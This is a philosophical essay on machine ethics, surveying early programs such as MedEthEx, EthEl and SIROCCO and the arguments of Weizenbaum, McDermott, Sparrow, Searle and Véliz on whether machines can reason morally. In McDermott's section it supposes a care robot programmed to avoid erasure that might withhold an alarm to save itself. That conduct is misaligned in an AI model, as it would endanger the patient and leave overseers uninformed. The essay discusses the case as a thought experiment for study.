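MedEthEx only gave advice, but the Andersons' next system, EthEl, acted on the principle itself. It chose when to remind a patient to take her medicine and when to notify an overseer that she had refused. By 2010 they had programmed a principle of this kind into Nao, a humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and send an email. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) write that Nao was, to their knowledge, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

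The overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long it would take for that good to be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each act satisfies or violates the three duties as the hours pass. If missing a heart drug could do considerable harm within four hours, the score for not reminding the patient gets worse quickly, while the score for a drug that matters little hardly changes. The robot issues a reminder once the principle favours reminding over not reminding. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

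EthEl is a sensible improvement on a robot that counts refusals and calls someone after the third. The Andersons held that EthEl minimally satisfied Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent within its small domain, because it used an ethical principle to calculate what to do. They seem to be right if the definition requires no more than that.

But the principle lost its condition about autonomy when it was adapted for the robot. MedEthEx challenged a refusal only if it was not fully autonomous. As Anderson and Anderson state Nao's principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The condition could hardly have stayed, because the patients are assumed to be competent adults and nothing the doctor enters concerns why a patient might refuse. If the robot applied MedEthEx's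 clauses and scored every refusal as fully autonomous, it would never notify anyone.

The difference matters for the woman in the first section, who knows what her medicine is for and refuses it anyway. A nurse using MedEthEx would record a fully autonomous refusal, and the program's output would be to accept it. Nao would email the doctor once the expected harm was great enough. The email could be defended, since telling a doctor is not the same as forcing someone to take a tablet, but the defence would need an argument about privacy and supervision. The verdicts used to train MedEthEx do not provide one, because they were about whether a health worker should raise the subject again.

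### Finding the relevant cases

Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, doubted that a program should give verdicts. He argued in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* that ethical principles are too abstract for anyone to apply easily by formal deduction, and that philosophers have never agreed which theory is best. His programs compared cases and left the decision to people.

Truth-Teller compared two cases in which someone had to decide whether to tell the truth. One might involve a doctor who could hide a bad prognosis, and the other a salesman who could hide a fault in a car. The program listed the reasons for and against telling the truth that the cases shared, those that were stronger in one case, and those that applied to only one. People had already described the cases in a form the program could compare.

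SIROCCO dealt with professional ethics for engineers. People first translated a new dilemma in detail into a formal language. The program then searched a store of earlier cases, recorded in the same language along with the principles that had settled them, and listed the cases and principles likely to be relevant. The user had to build an argument from them. SIROCCO succeeded in retrieving relevant cases, but it did worse than an ethics review board given the same task.

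SIROCCO had trouble working out which principles were relevant to a case even after people had formalised everything. MedEthEx did not have to do this, because its makers had chosen the three relevant duties in advance. The Andersons thought this was fair, since a problem that nobody can define in general may still be definable in a narrow enough area.

### A network without principles

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried to build a moral program that did not use principles. Philosophers known as particularists hold that good moral judgement does not depend on principles. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, had occasionally hinted that neural networks might work this way. Guarini trained a small network to classify cases of killing and of allowing someone to die as acceptable or unacceptable, given a description of the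 act, the motive and the consequences. People supplied the classifications for training. The network then gave plausible classifications of a variety of cases it had not seen, although no one had given it a rule.

Guarini did not think this showed that the particularists were right, mainly because an agent must be able to question what it first learned. If the people who trained the network had classified some cases wrongly, the network would learn their mistakes. Designing a machine that cannot revise its training therefore assumes that its trainers made none. Guarini thought that, for people at least, some of this revision involves stating a principle. Someone who has approved of one killing and condemned a very similar one has to find a morally relevant difference between them or change her mind about one. When she looks for a difference, she is asking what general feature could justify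 treating them differently.

Guarini's network could not do this, nor could it give reasons for its answers. MedEthEx, by contrast, had a principle that anyone could read but could consider only three duties. Guarini's argument is about what moral agents need in order to correct themselves, so a larger network's greater accuracy would not prove him wrong. One would have to see whether the network could find its own mistakes.

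### Proofs and maxims

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello were more worried about trust. People will want some assurance that a hospital robot won't do anything forbidden. The three proposed writing the robot's ethical code in deontic logic, a branch of logic for reasoning about what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. The system takes a code that people have chosen, together with statements about the situation, and produces a proof that a computer can check and a person can read in ordinary English. Ideally, the proofs would show that the robot performs only permissible acts, and that it performs every obligatory act except where obligations tie or conflict.

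A simple proof might start from the premises that a robot must call a doctor when a missed dose threatens a patient's life, and that this missed dose does so. It follows that the robot must call. The logic guarantees that the conclusion follows, but not that the rule is good or that missing the dose is dangerous. Bringsjord and his colleagues were open about not committing to any particular ethical content, and offered a way to make a robot follow whatever code people gave it. Their method would therefore make a robot obey a bad code as reliably as a good one. Others have doubted whether such logics are efficient enough to be practical.

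Thomas Powers asked whether a machine could produce its own moral code. Under Kant's test, we should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that we could also will as a universal law. Powers sketched a machine that would take a maxim as input, turn it into a rule for everyone, and check it for contradictions. It would then classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. This was the most ambitious of the early designs because nobody would have to label cases.

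Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep shows what the machine would need. If everyone did this, no one would believe such promises, and he could not borrow this way. The contradiction appears only when one adds to the maxim the facts that people lend because they believe the borrower's promise, and that they stop believing people who always break their word. Powers accepted that his machine would need a theory of common sense to provide such facts, and a logic in which a general assumption can survive occasional exceptions.

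Powers also saw a problem with the order in which a machine considers maxims. If a new maxim contradicts one it has already accepted, it has to reject one of them. The simplest policy is to reject the new one, but then two machines could examine the same maxims in a different order and end up with different moralities. He said the machine would need rules of priority for accepting new maxims. Someone would have to supply those rules, and it is hard to see how they could be morally neutral.

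A later paper, *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), reports a working system rather than a sketch. The system was built in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs, and uses a deontic logic that can express obligations that hold only in certain circumstances. It outperformed two earlier implementations of Kant's ethics on tests of how faithful each was to the philosophical literature on Kant, which is good evidence that a computer can apply a sophisticated reading of a theory. But someone who rejects Kant's ethics has no reason to treat the system's results as moral advice.

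### What people supplied

In all these projects, people decided in advance which features of a situation could count, and someone had to describe each case in those terms. People also set the standard for a right answer. It was a set of verdicts in MedEthEx and Guarini's network and a theory in JEREMY and the Kantian designs, while Bringsjord and his colleagues left it to whoever wrote the code. The Andersons have always been open about this. The method on their project's website first establishes cases where people generally agree, and a program then combines them into a principle.

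People had to translate cases by hand largely because the technology was limited. Rauch and Weber, in *ProEthica*, use language models to read a written case and extract nine kinds of component, including roles, obligations, events and constraints, which is comparable to work people did by hand for SIROCCO. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* reports preliminary tests on cases from an American engineering ethics board, which indicate that the system can find relevant precedents and produce structured analyses in line with engineering ethics. Later programs are also less narrow than the early ones. Anderson and Anderson went on to build GenEth, a general analyser of dilemmas, and Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *METHAD*, describe an adviser for a range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

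The choice of relevant features is harder to classify. A language model does not need a list of three duties, but the person who writes up a case for it has already chosen some of the relevant features. Someone who reports that a patient refused a drug because of false rumours has already noticed that the rumours matter. A robot in the patient's kitchen would have to pick out the rumours from everything else she said that morning. None of the early programs attempted this, so they give no reason to think that machines could never do it.

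The need for a standard of right answers looks more permanent. Anderson and colleagues conceded that their system could learn a principle only as far as ethical experts agreed about the cases. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had proposed replacing the experts with what Anderson and Anderson report as "democracy-dependent algorithms", which would search the web for what people have considered acceptable and use statistics to answer new questions. Such a system would rely on many strangers instead of a few ethicists, but any machine that learns from moral verdicts must begin with somebody's. This dependence doesn't by itself show that machines don't reason morally, because children begin with other people's verdicts too.

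MedEthEx could revise its principle if an ethicist supplied a new case that did not fit, but it always kept the ethicist's verdicts. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is supposed to allow changes to both principles and verdicts. A doctor who saw the rule that her own verdicts implied might find it intolerable and decide that she had been wrong about one of the patients. A program could search for the verdict whose removal would make the rule simplest. But programs that took the verdicts as given cannot show whether a machine could reject a verdict because the rule behind it was *unjust*, or what it would have to understand to do so.

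## The case that moral judgement is more than calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that no improvement to these programs, such as a longer list of duties or fuller descriptions of the cases, would make a computer fit to be a judge or a psychiatrist. His worry came partly from ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who says little and turns the patient's remarks into questions. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and applied the rules attached to them, so a remark containing "everybody" might bring the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, reports that Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because one of the speakers can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. People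 still confided in the program, and he was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it.

### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum granted that "instrumental reason", the kind that finds means to a given end, can make decisions, but he insisted that there is "all the difference between deciding and choosing". Just Tech's short guide to the book explains that deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take in non-mathematical things such as emotions.

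The care robot decides to call the doctor when its estimate of harm outweighs its figure for autonomy. A nurse who has known the patient for years may remember how the woman cared for her dying husband and what she said about it afterwards. The nurse may also remember her own mother's last months. Weizenbaum would presumably say that the nurse chooses, because her judgement of what matters comes from living a human life. But he thought people sometimes fail to judge when they should. He quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt's complaint about government policy makers who "did not judge; they calculated".

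John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of the book in 1976. He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made Weizenbaum's views hard to determine. He also attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics, and listed the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans as one of its main points.

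In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said that computer intelligence has a limit. He quoted his own book, which says that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He had also written that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right, but he argued that nobody ought to give them such tasks. A computer does not learn about the world as a human being does, by growing up among other people, so he thought its intelligence must remain alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs". Because this objection concerns where a computer's knowledge comes from, greater reasoning power would not answer it.

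McCarthy had a better objection than the political one. He observed that computers should not do a task that nobody should do, but psychotherapy is sometimes worth doing, and he saw no good reason to forbid a machine from doing it if it could cure people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses by it. He feared that a patient in machine therapy would learn to regard himself as a mere object. He thought many surgeons already see their patients as things to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. A surgeon needs some distance to cut into living flesh, but he should still perceive the patient as a whole person, which, on this view, a machine therapist does not do.

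The surgeons example also supports McCarthy. If human professionals often treat people as objects, a patient may be no better off with a human being than with a machine that at least listens patiently. Weizenbaum stated a belief about what would happen to human culture, and said openly that one might disagree with it. Researchers could study whether the patients of a machine therapist come to think less of themselves. If those patients thought of themselves much as other patients do, little would remain of this objection.

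The idea that judgement needs a human life is harder to answer. In his review of the book, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) dismissed most of its case against artificial intelligence as repeated assertions of faith, but he agreed that the knowledge behind compassion and judgement requires "the life-long experience of having been human". He added that we should demand the same of the people we trust for ethical leadership. He was much less patient with the suggestion that nobody could ever understand the human brain. Biologists had once held that chemistry could not explain how cells reproduce, and he blamed this view for long delays in working out the structure of DNA, which proved remarkably simple.

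The best reply to Weizenbaum goes further than Lederberg did. People may learn what matters to a frightened patient by living a human life, but that doesn't show there is no other way to learn it. Lederberg thought a complex program was an experiment that only experience could validate. If a program kept giving the advice an experienced nurse would give, in new cases as well as familiar ones, it would be hard to maintain that it lacked her knowledge. Weizenbaum could still object to its reasons. But Moor replied that an outsider may lack only information. To answer that, Weizenbaum needed to show that some of what the nurse knows is not information, and he assumes this more than he proves it when he distinguishes deciding from choosing.

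His argument works better as a warning about which tasks to give to machines. People may have good reason to want a human judge even if a machine would reach the same verdicts, just as they may want friends to visit them in hospital when a machine could bring the same news.

### A program with nothing to lose

In 2008 the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that a program could reason about ethics and still be unable to make ethical decisions. An *ethical reasoner*, in his terms, works out what ethics prescribes. He thought this differed from other kinds of reasoning mainly in being extremely difficult, because it involves drawing analogies between cases, deciding whether vague precepts apply, and resolving conflicts among them. An *ethical decision-maker* must also know what an ethical conflict is, which McDermott took to be a clash between self-interest and what ethics prescribes.

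On this view, giving a reasoner the power to act does not make it a decision-maker. The Andersons gave a reasoner something very like that power when they put a principle of the kind MedEthEx had learned into a robot that could send emails. The robot could then act on its verdicts, but nothing was at stake for it.

McDermott anticipated the suggestion that a program's interests could conflict with its duty. He constructed a scenario, which he admitted was fanciful, in which a program seems to face such a conflict, and he argued that no predicament of this sort would be a real ethical conflict. The care robot can illustrate his idea. Suppose the manufacturer erases any robot that raises too many alarms, and has also programmed its robots to avoid being erased. The woman refuses her heart drug for the third day, and the robot works out that it ought to call the doctor, but it has already raised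 so many alarms that it will be erased if it calls.

The robot's position looks like that of a nurse who has given a patient the wrong dose and will lose her job if she reports it, but the nurse faces a struggle that the robot doesn't. She knows what she ought to do, but part of her badly wants not to do it, and she still has to bring herself to act. The robot has one number for the patient's safety and another for its own survival, and an engineer chose how to weigh them. Once it has compared them, it has nothing left to struggle with. If it stayed silent, we would blame its designers for choosing bad weights rather than call the robot a coward.

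In *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), McDermott concluded that automating ethical behaviour requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. He also complained that people working on machine ethics had little to say about what would make a machine ethical or unethical.

The best answer to McDermott's argument is Moor's remark, made a year earlier, that robots might be more like angels than like us. A robot that never wants to stay silent lacks a human weakness, and it seems strange to count this against its ethics. To meet McDermott's requirement, the engineers would have to give it a desire that sometimes kept it from calling the doctor, which would make it a worse carer. *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010) makes a similar point. Some theorists regard the conflict between selfish inclination and duty as the central problem of moral agency, but this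 assumes a psychology that artificial agents may not have.

Kant, who emphasized duty, would have agreed with part of this. He thought a perfectly good will, such as God's, would never be subject to an "ought" because it would already want whatever the moral law required, and he did not consider such a will any less moral than ours.

McDermott required that a decision-maker *know* what an ethical conflict is, which does not commit him to saying that temptation is good. An angel might not know, and so could be baffled by the nurse who hides her mistake and be a poor judge of how to help her. If knowing means being able to recognise such conflicts and predict what people do in them, a machine might manage it without ever having been in one, much as a doctor who has never craved alcohol can treat alcoholics. If it means having been tempted oneself, McDermott needs a reason why only those who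 have been tempted can make ethical decisions. A critic might find one in the view that moral reasoning requires a conscious subject, but that is a separate argument.

McDermott's definition of ethical conflict also seems too narrow. The health workers whom MedEthEx advised had nothing to gain from either answer. They had to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse, which is surely an ethical conflict too, although McDermott would have classed it as reasoning. People with no selfish motive may still find a decision agonising because they are the ones who have to make it.

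### The son and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, describes such a decision. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells them to stop, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. Zack left no instructions. He is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam, an only child, loves him and doesn't want him to die.

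A friend tells Adam about a new phone app, a "moral machine" trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. Given the relevant details, it can reproduce very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam consults it, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a car with a strange noise to a garage and follows the engineer's advice without further thought. Brian and Charles are being sensible, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they made the best choice they could with the information they had. But if Adam later comes to think that his father should have lived, he will feel remorse about what *he* did, and it won't console him that the app was the best available.

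Sparrow takes his explanation from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone with the skill could do Brian's sum for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Adam's character and history are part of his problem. He may have to ask whether to honour what his father argued or how his father lived, and a stranger with the same medical facts would not face that question. Adam can still get the answer wrong, and he cannot make it right by approving of it.

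People also go wrong differently in moral judgement than in calculation. If Brian hurries and gets the interest wrong, his haste caused the mistake, but the mistake itself is a wrong number. But if Adam thinks sentimentally about his father, the sentimentality is part of what is wrong with his judgement. Gaita calls failings like sentimentality ways of being wrong, as distinct from causes of error.

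In the second half of the argument, about advice, Sparrow accepts that Adam may ask people what to do, and that asking can show how seriously he takes the matter. But the weight of the answer depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through such a decision and banal on a tea towel. People can "stand behind" their words because their lives give the words weight, and because their faces and voices show whether they are serious. A machine has no such life or face, so at most it can advise Adam as a book can. Sparrow concludes that "wise machines cannot distinguish themselves from foolish machines", and that we therefore cannot sensibly call any machine wise or foolish.

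### Advice from strangers, books and machines

Much of what is wrong with Adam's conduct would still be wrong if no machine were involved. Suppose he writes to a panel of human ethicists, does whatever they recommend and sleeps just as soundly. He is as shallow as before, even though everyone on the panel can reason morally, so his shallowness cannot show that the app is unable to reason morally. It does show that he should not let anybody else's verdict settle the question for him, which is a good reason not to hand such decisions to machines or to human experts.

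Sparrow's claims about moral authority are more specific to machines, but books raise a difficulty for them. A woman might write a memoir about letting her own father die. Adam never sees her face, yet her book could give him what Sparrow values most, advice from someone who has faced the same dilemma. A machine that produced the same pages would not have faced it, and Adam would have reason to feel cheated if he found out. So Sparrow seems right that a machine lacks something here, but the problem is not the lack of a face, since books lack that too.

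A stranger's advice can help Adam if he can check it for himself. Suppose a stranger in the hospital corridor overhears him talking to a doctor. She says that he keeps describing what he himself could bear, and asks what his father could bear. Adam may see at once that he has been thinking about the wrong person. He doesn't need to know anything about her life, because he can check her remark against what he knows of his own thoughts. The same question would help him just as much if he read it on his phone. But if she told him that he would be able to live with his decision, her experience would matter a great deal, because he would have to take her word for it.

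Sparrow would reply that the content of the best moral advice cannot be separated from the person who gives it. That is plausible for comfort and testimony, but not for every remark that helps someone think. He allows that anyone may usefully explain a piece of ethical theory, although he finds such advice "all too often" unable to move people. So a machine could lack moral authority and still work out something true and important about Adam's situation. The argument about authority does not settle whether working this out deserves to be called moral reasoning.

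Sparrow has another argument, about the machine's own decisions. He grants that machines may act with better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. But he says that these decisions are never decisions *for them*, because we cannot make sense of a machine's feeling remorse. He can still say that a hospital ethics committee reasons morally about Zack, although the dilemma is Adam's, because its members could feel remorse for advising Adam carelessly and so have a moral problem of their own, which the machine does not. His case against moral machines then depends on remorse. He doubts that anything a machine produced could remove our uncertainty about whether it felt any, since we recognise remorse in creatures with expressive bodies who share our daily lives. Someone who thinks that working out the right act is enough will want a reason to require remorse as well, and Adam's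 case does not provide one.

In *On Computable Morality* (2011), which considers machines as moral advisers, the researcher Blay Whitby insisted on separating the question of whether a machine could reason well from the question of whether people should consult it. Sparrow cites him among the sources for the idea of putting moral expertise into an app, but Whitby also asked whether society should control or even ban such work. He wrote that people were already using machines to give moral advice, and sometimes to make moral decisions. Nobody knew how the public would react when it found out, or how this would affect people's moral beliefs and behaviour.

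Susan Anderson's proposal to start with machines that only give advice relies on users to keep making the decisions, which Adam does not do. ELIZA gives some reason to think that other people would also leave decisions to a machine, since its users treated it as a confidant although it understood nothing they said. Their attachment shows how little a program needs to do before people credit it with understanding. It does not prove that they would have followed its advice about a dying parent, and ELIZA gave almost no advice. Weizenbaum raised another worry in 1972, writing that when no human being is responsible for "what the machine says", people have no basis on which to challenge it.

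Weizenbaum also distrusted human moral experts. He wrote in his book that people with a firm sense of their own identity don't need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought applying it to particular cases would require a priesthood. Weizenbaum replied that he had meant the opposite, since nobody needs a priesthood to tell them what they must do. Adam's app is somewhat like a priesthood, and so would be a panel of ethicists whose rulings everyone followed.

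The danger depends partly on the adviser's design. Whitby noted that there may be right and wrong technical ways to produce machine moral advice, and that conventional rule-based systems may be more predictable than other kinds. If Adam's app had only retrieved relevant cases, as SIROCCO did, he could still have counted the cases on each side and followed the majority, but the app would not have told him what to do.

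## The case that moral reasoning needs a conscious subject

Sparrow's case against moral machines rested on remorse, which has to be felt. Other critics have made different demands, which are easily confused. One critic might doubt that the care robot understands what "harm" means. Another might grant that it understands the word but deny that the woman's danger is ever *its reason* for calling the doctor. A third might hold that nothing without feelings can reason morally, however well it handles words and reasons. People usually understand words, act for reasons and have feelings, but one of these abilities can be present without another. A man who has stopped caring about anybody still knows what "harm" means, though it no longer moves him, and a newborn baby feels pain without understanding a word.

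Only the demand for feeling is explicitly a demand for consciousness. Philosophers who make it usually mean phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, contrasts both with access consciousness, which requires only that information be available for uses such as memory and reasoning. A robot could have access consciousness without feeling anything. Much of the disagreement between the critics and their opponents is about whether understanding and acting for reasons require more than access consciousness.

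### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle asked his readers to imagine him locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him slips of paper covered in Chinese characters, and an English rulebook, which identifies the characters by shape alone, tells him which ones to send back. The people outside think of the slips as questions and answers, but he doesn't know this.

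1. The man in the room does what a computer does when it runs a program, which is to manipulate symbols by their shape according to rules.
2. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He understands no Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding, and a computer that understood Chinese would need something besides its program.

Searle accepted that a machine can think, because he thought the brain was a machine that does. He attributed the brain's thinking to biological powers that a program doesn't supply.

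Suppose the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room contains MedEthEx's four clauses. A slip arrives with the numbers 2, 0 and −2 under three Chinese headings, and the man sends back the characters for "try again". He could do this for years without learning that there were any patients. If someone changed the headings from harm, benefit and autonomy to rain, wind and snow, he would send out the same slips. The numbers are about harm only because the health workers who supply them use them to represent harm. A functionalist can agree, since a number in a column has very little of the role that the idea of harm has in a person's thinking.

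A language model is a harder case because its training has linked "harm" to injuries, apologies, insurance claims and much else, so changing the word in a question changes the answer. Searle could instead exchange "harm" and "rain" in every text the model learned from. The model would then write about rain exactly as it now writes about harm. But if English speakers had always used the two words that way, "rain" would mean harm. English speakers, however, have also been hurt and have seen other people hurt, and a model trained only on text has had neither experience.

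One answer to Searle, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only a part of the computer, comparable to its processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese. On this view, the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands it. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The man is now the whole system, and Searle says he still understands no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that one head would then contain two sets of abilities. If you asked the man in English what he had just been discussing in Chinese, he couldn't tell you, but if you asked in Chinese you would get a fluent answer. Searle assumes that any understanding in the man's head would have to be *his*. The systems reply shows a gap in the argument, between what the man understands and what the system understands, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands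 anything.

Defenders of the *robot reply* accept that text alone may not be enough, and propose connecting the program to cameras and limbs. The care robot's figure for harm would then rise when the woman fell, and cause the robot to fetch help. Searle answered that the camera only sends more symbols into the room, and that the man doesn't know they come from a camera. But the question was whether the robot understands, and the man is again only a part of it. A figure that rises when people get hurt and directs help to them is much more plausibly about harm than a number somebody typed in.

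A machine that cannot feel may respond to signs of suffering rather than to suffering itself. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines an algorithm that tries to avoid suffering by not making people frown or cry. It would refuse to vaccinate children. A programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the algorithm will still follow the same proxy and go wrong in the next case nobody foresaw. This is a fair objection to any robot designed to measure harm by a few outward signs. It applies less clearly to a system that can learn why vaccination was an exception and recognise other cases of the same kind.

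### Acting for a reason

Even if a robot understands what harm is, its critics can still deny that it acts for the right reasons. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this in 2015 about autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. They claimed that no set of rules could capture moral judgement, but they also offered an argument that was meant to work even if the weapons decided as well as human soldiers. They compared such weapons to a soldier who keeps to the laws of war but fights because he hates the enemy's race, and to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by killing people. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he only ever shot people he was permitted to shoot.

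Their argument can be set out in five steps.

1. There is a serious moral objection to letting something make life-and-death decisions in war if it cannot act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have certain mental states. On one theory they are a belief and a desire, and on another an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such mental states.
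4. So autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to using them, even if they decide as well as soldiers do.

They accepted that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

A functionalist would reject the third premise. If a belief is whatever plays a belief's role, it is an open question whether a given machine has any. One state of the care robot registers that the woman has missed three doses, and another pushes it towards preventing harm. Together they cause the phone call, roughly as beliefs and desires cause our actions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) supports the functionalist here. It considers theories on which belief is a matter of how one is disposed to behave and think, and theories on which it is a matter of how others can best interpret one's behaviour. It concludes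 that on all the viable theories of both kinds, language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires.

One objection to such theories is that some versions might attribute beliefs to a thermometer. Daniel Dennett answers that we should attribute beliefs to a system only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This excludes thermometers but still allows a system to have beliefs without feeling anything.

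The critics have a stronger argument when they appeal to desire. The hedonic theory ties desire to pleasure, so it apparently implies that a machine that cannot be conscious cannot want anything, and therefore, on the first account in step 2, cannot act for a reason. *AI Wellbeing* acknowledges this, but holds that one can at least conceive of an agent whose desires move it to act out of duty without any pleasure. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reaches a similar view by drawing on John Rawls, who held that citizens have two moral powers: a sense of justice, which involves an effective desire to act from principles of justice, and the ability to form and revise a view of what is worth pursuing in life. The paper argues that an AI without sentience could in principle have both, and treats the idea that desire requires feeling as one controversial view among several. It also admits that philosophers'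 disagreement about the nature of desire does not prove that the moral powers do not require sentience.

Semler argues that each part of responding to moral reasons is possible without phenomenal consciousness. If a short cut home would injure a bystander, an agent that responds to moral reasons has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the short cut, and be ready to choose differently if the facts were different. Suppose an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. It seems to have acted for a moral reason, whether or not the wanting felt like anything. This standard for responding to reasons is high, and Semler does not think simple chatbots meet it. So premise 3 may well be true of most existing machines, but the argument works only if it is also true of any machine that decides as well as a soldier.

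Other critics have doubted the first premise. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that human soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, and argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong ones are morally preferable. A patient might similarly prefer a robot that cannot be spiteful to a nurse who usually isn't. Purves and Jenkins could reply that having no bad reasons is not the same as having good ones. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which they later wrote with Skerker, holds that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. If that is because such agents have never experienced anything, then their lack of beliefs and desires was never the main problem.

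### Moral zombies

The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that moral agency requires consciousness, because nothing can deliberate or understand moral rules without it. He also thought it made no sense to punish or reward something that couldn't experience anything. The second point concerns responsibility, which the Andersons had already set aside. The point about deliberation is more relevant, but it needs support to answer Moor's comparison with chess.

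Steve Torrance, who works on the philosophy of artificial agents, had suggested one kind of support in 2008, an "organic view" of ethics. On this view, a moral agent must have *empathic rationality*, meaning that its reasoning about other beings depends on its own capacity to feel. The view also holds that sentience probably requires a living body that organises and maintains itself, so a computer would not be sentient. Torrance allowed that the organic view might be wrong, and asked only that people in machine ethics take it seriously. Its two parts are independent, so someone could accept that morality needs sentience and still hope to build a sentient machine.

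Véliz accepts the first part and leaves the second open. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects the vulnerable and apologises for its mistakes without feeling anything. Véliz thinks we can conceive of such a creature but not of its being a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in some of what they do. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Even if the zombie moves its foot, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Its "values" can only be items on a list, perhaps ranked by number. She concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents would have to be full ethical agents, because only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

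Much of this depends on Véliz's claim that "entities that do not feel cannot value". She supports it with David Hume's view that beliefs never move us to act without passions. But as Semler points out, Hume's present-day followers mostly define a desire by what it does together with beliefs, not by how it feels. So one can agree with Hume that action takes desire as well as belief and still think a machine could have both.

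Véliz also argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it is to inflict it. Semler replies that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use whenever we think about other people's pain. A being without feelings could know that people in pain want it to stop, how it affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. We don't know what it is like to be an octopus in pain, but we can understand why it would be wrong to hurt one.

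Véliz can answer that we have at least felt *some* pain. She thinks we need a sense of what pleasure and pain are like to sympathise with a woman in labour, but we don't need to have gone through childbirth ourselves. Semler asks why so little experience should help so much. Someone who has only been sad cannot claim on that basis to understand depression, and a depressed friend could reasonably resent the claim.

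This reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who has been sad may not know what depression is like, but she does know that a state of mind can be bad to be in, and that may be what she needs to know. A zombie could presumably learn this only by being told or by working it out from how people behave, so its moral knowledge would be second-hand in a way that ours isn't. It might still be able to reason from that knowledge, as a historian who has never been in a war can reason about one. Semler asks believers in the consciousness requirement to explain why second-hand knowledge is not enough. He concedes that the case against the requirement is partly speculative, since nobody has met a being with moral understanding and no consciousness.

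Véliz also has a practical reason for her view. If people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them may escape blame for the harm they do. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, but not evidence about whether it is one.

### People who act well without sympathy

Zombies are hypothetical, so philosophers have looked for real people who lack some of the relevant feelings. Véliz uses psychopaths to show that intelligence alone does not produce morality. They can be very intelligent, discuss moral arguments, and report what other people think is wrong, but they feel no guilt and no sympathy for their victims. She agrees with philosophers who hold that psychopaths are therefore not full moral agents.

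Yet psychopaths are sentient, so their case could directly show at most that moral agents need *moral* emotions. Véliz acknowledges this, and adds that feeling guilt or compassion requires being able to feel at all. She also cites evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may understand morality but be bad at living by it, or that their conduct may come from wider failures of rational self-control. The comparison with machines is also imperfect, because a psychopath is dangerous when he has selfish desires and no sympathy to restrain them, whereas a machine need not have selfish desires. This was the point of Moor's remark about angels.

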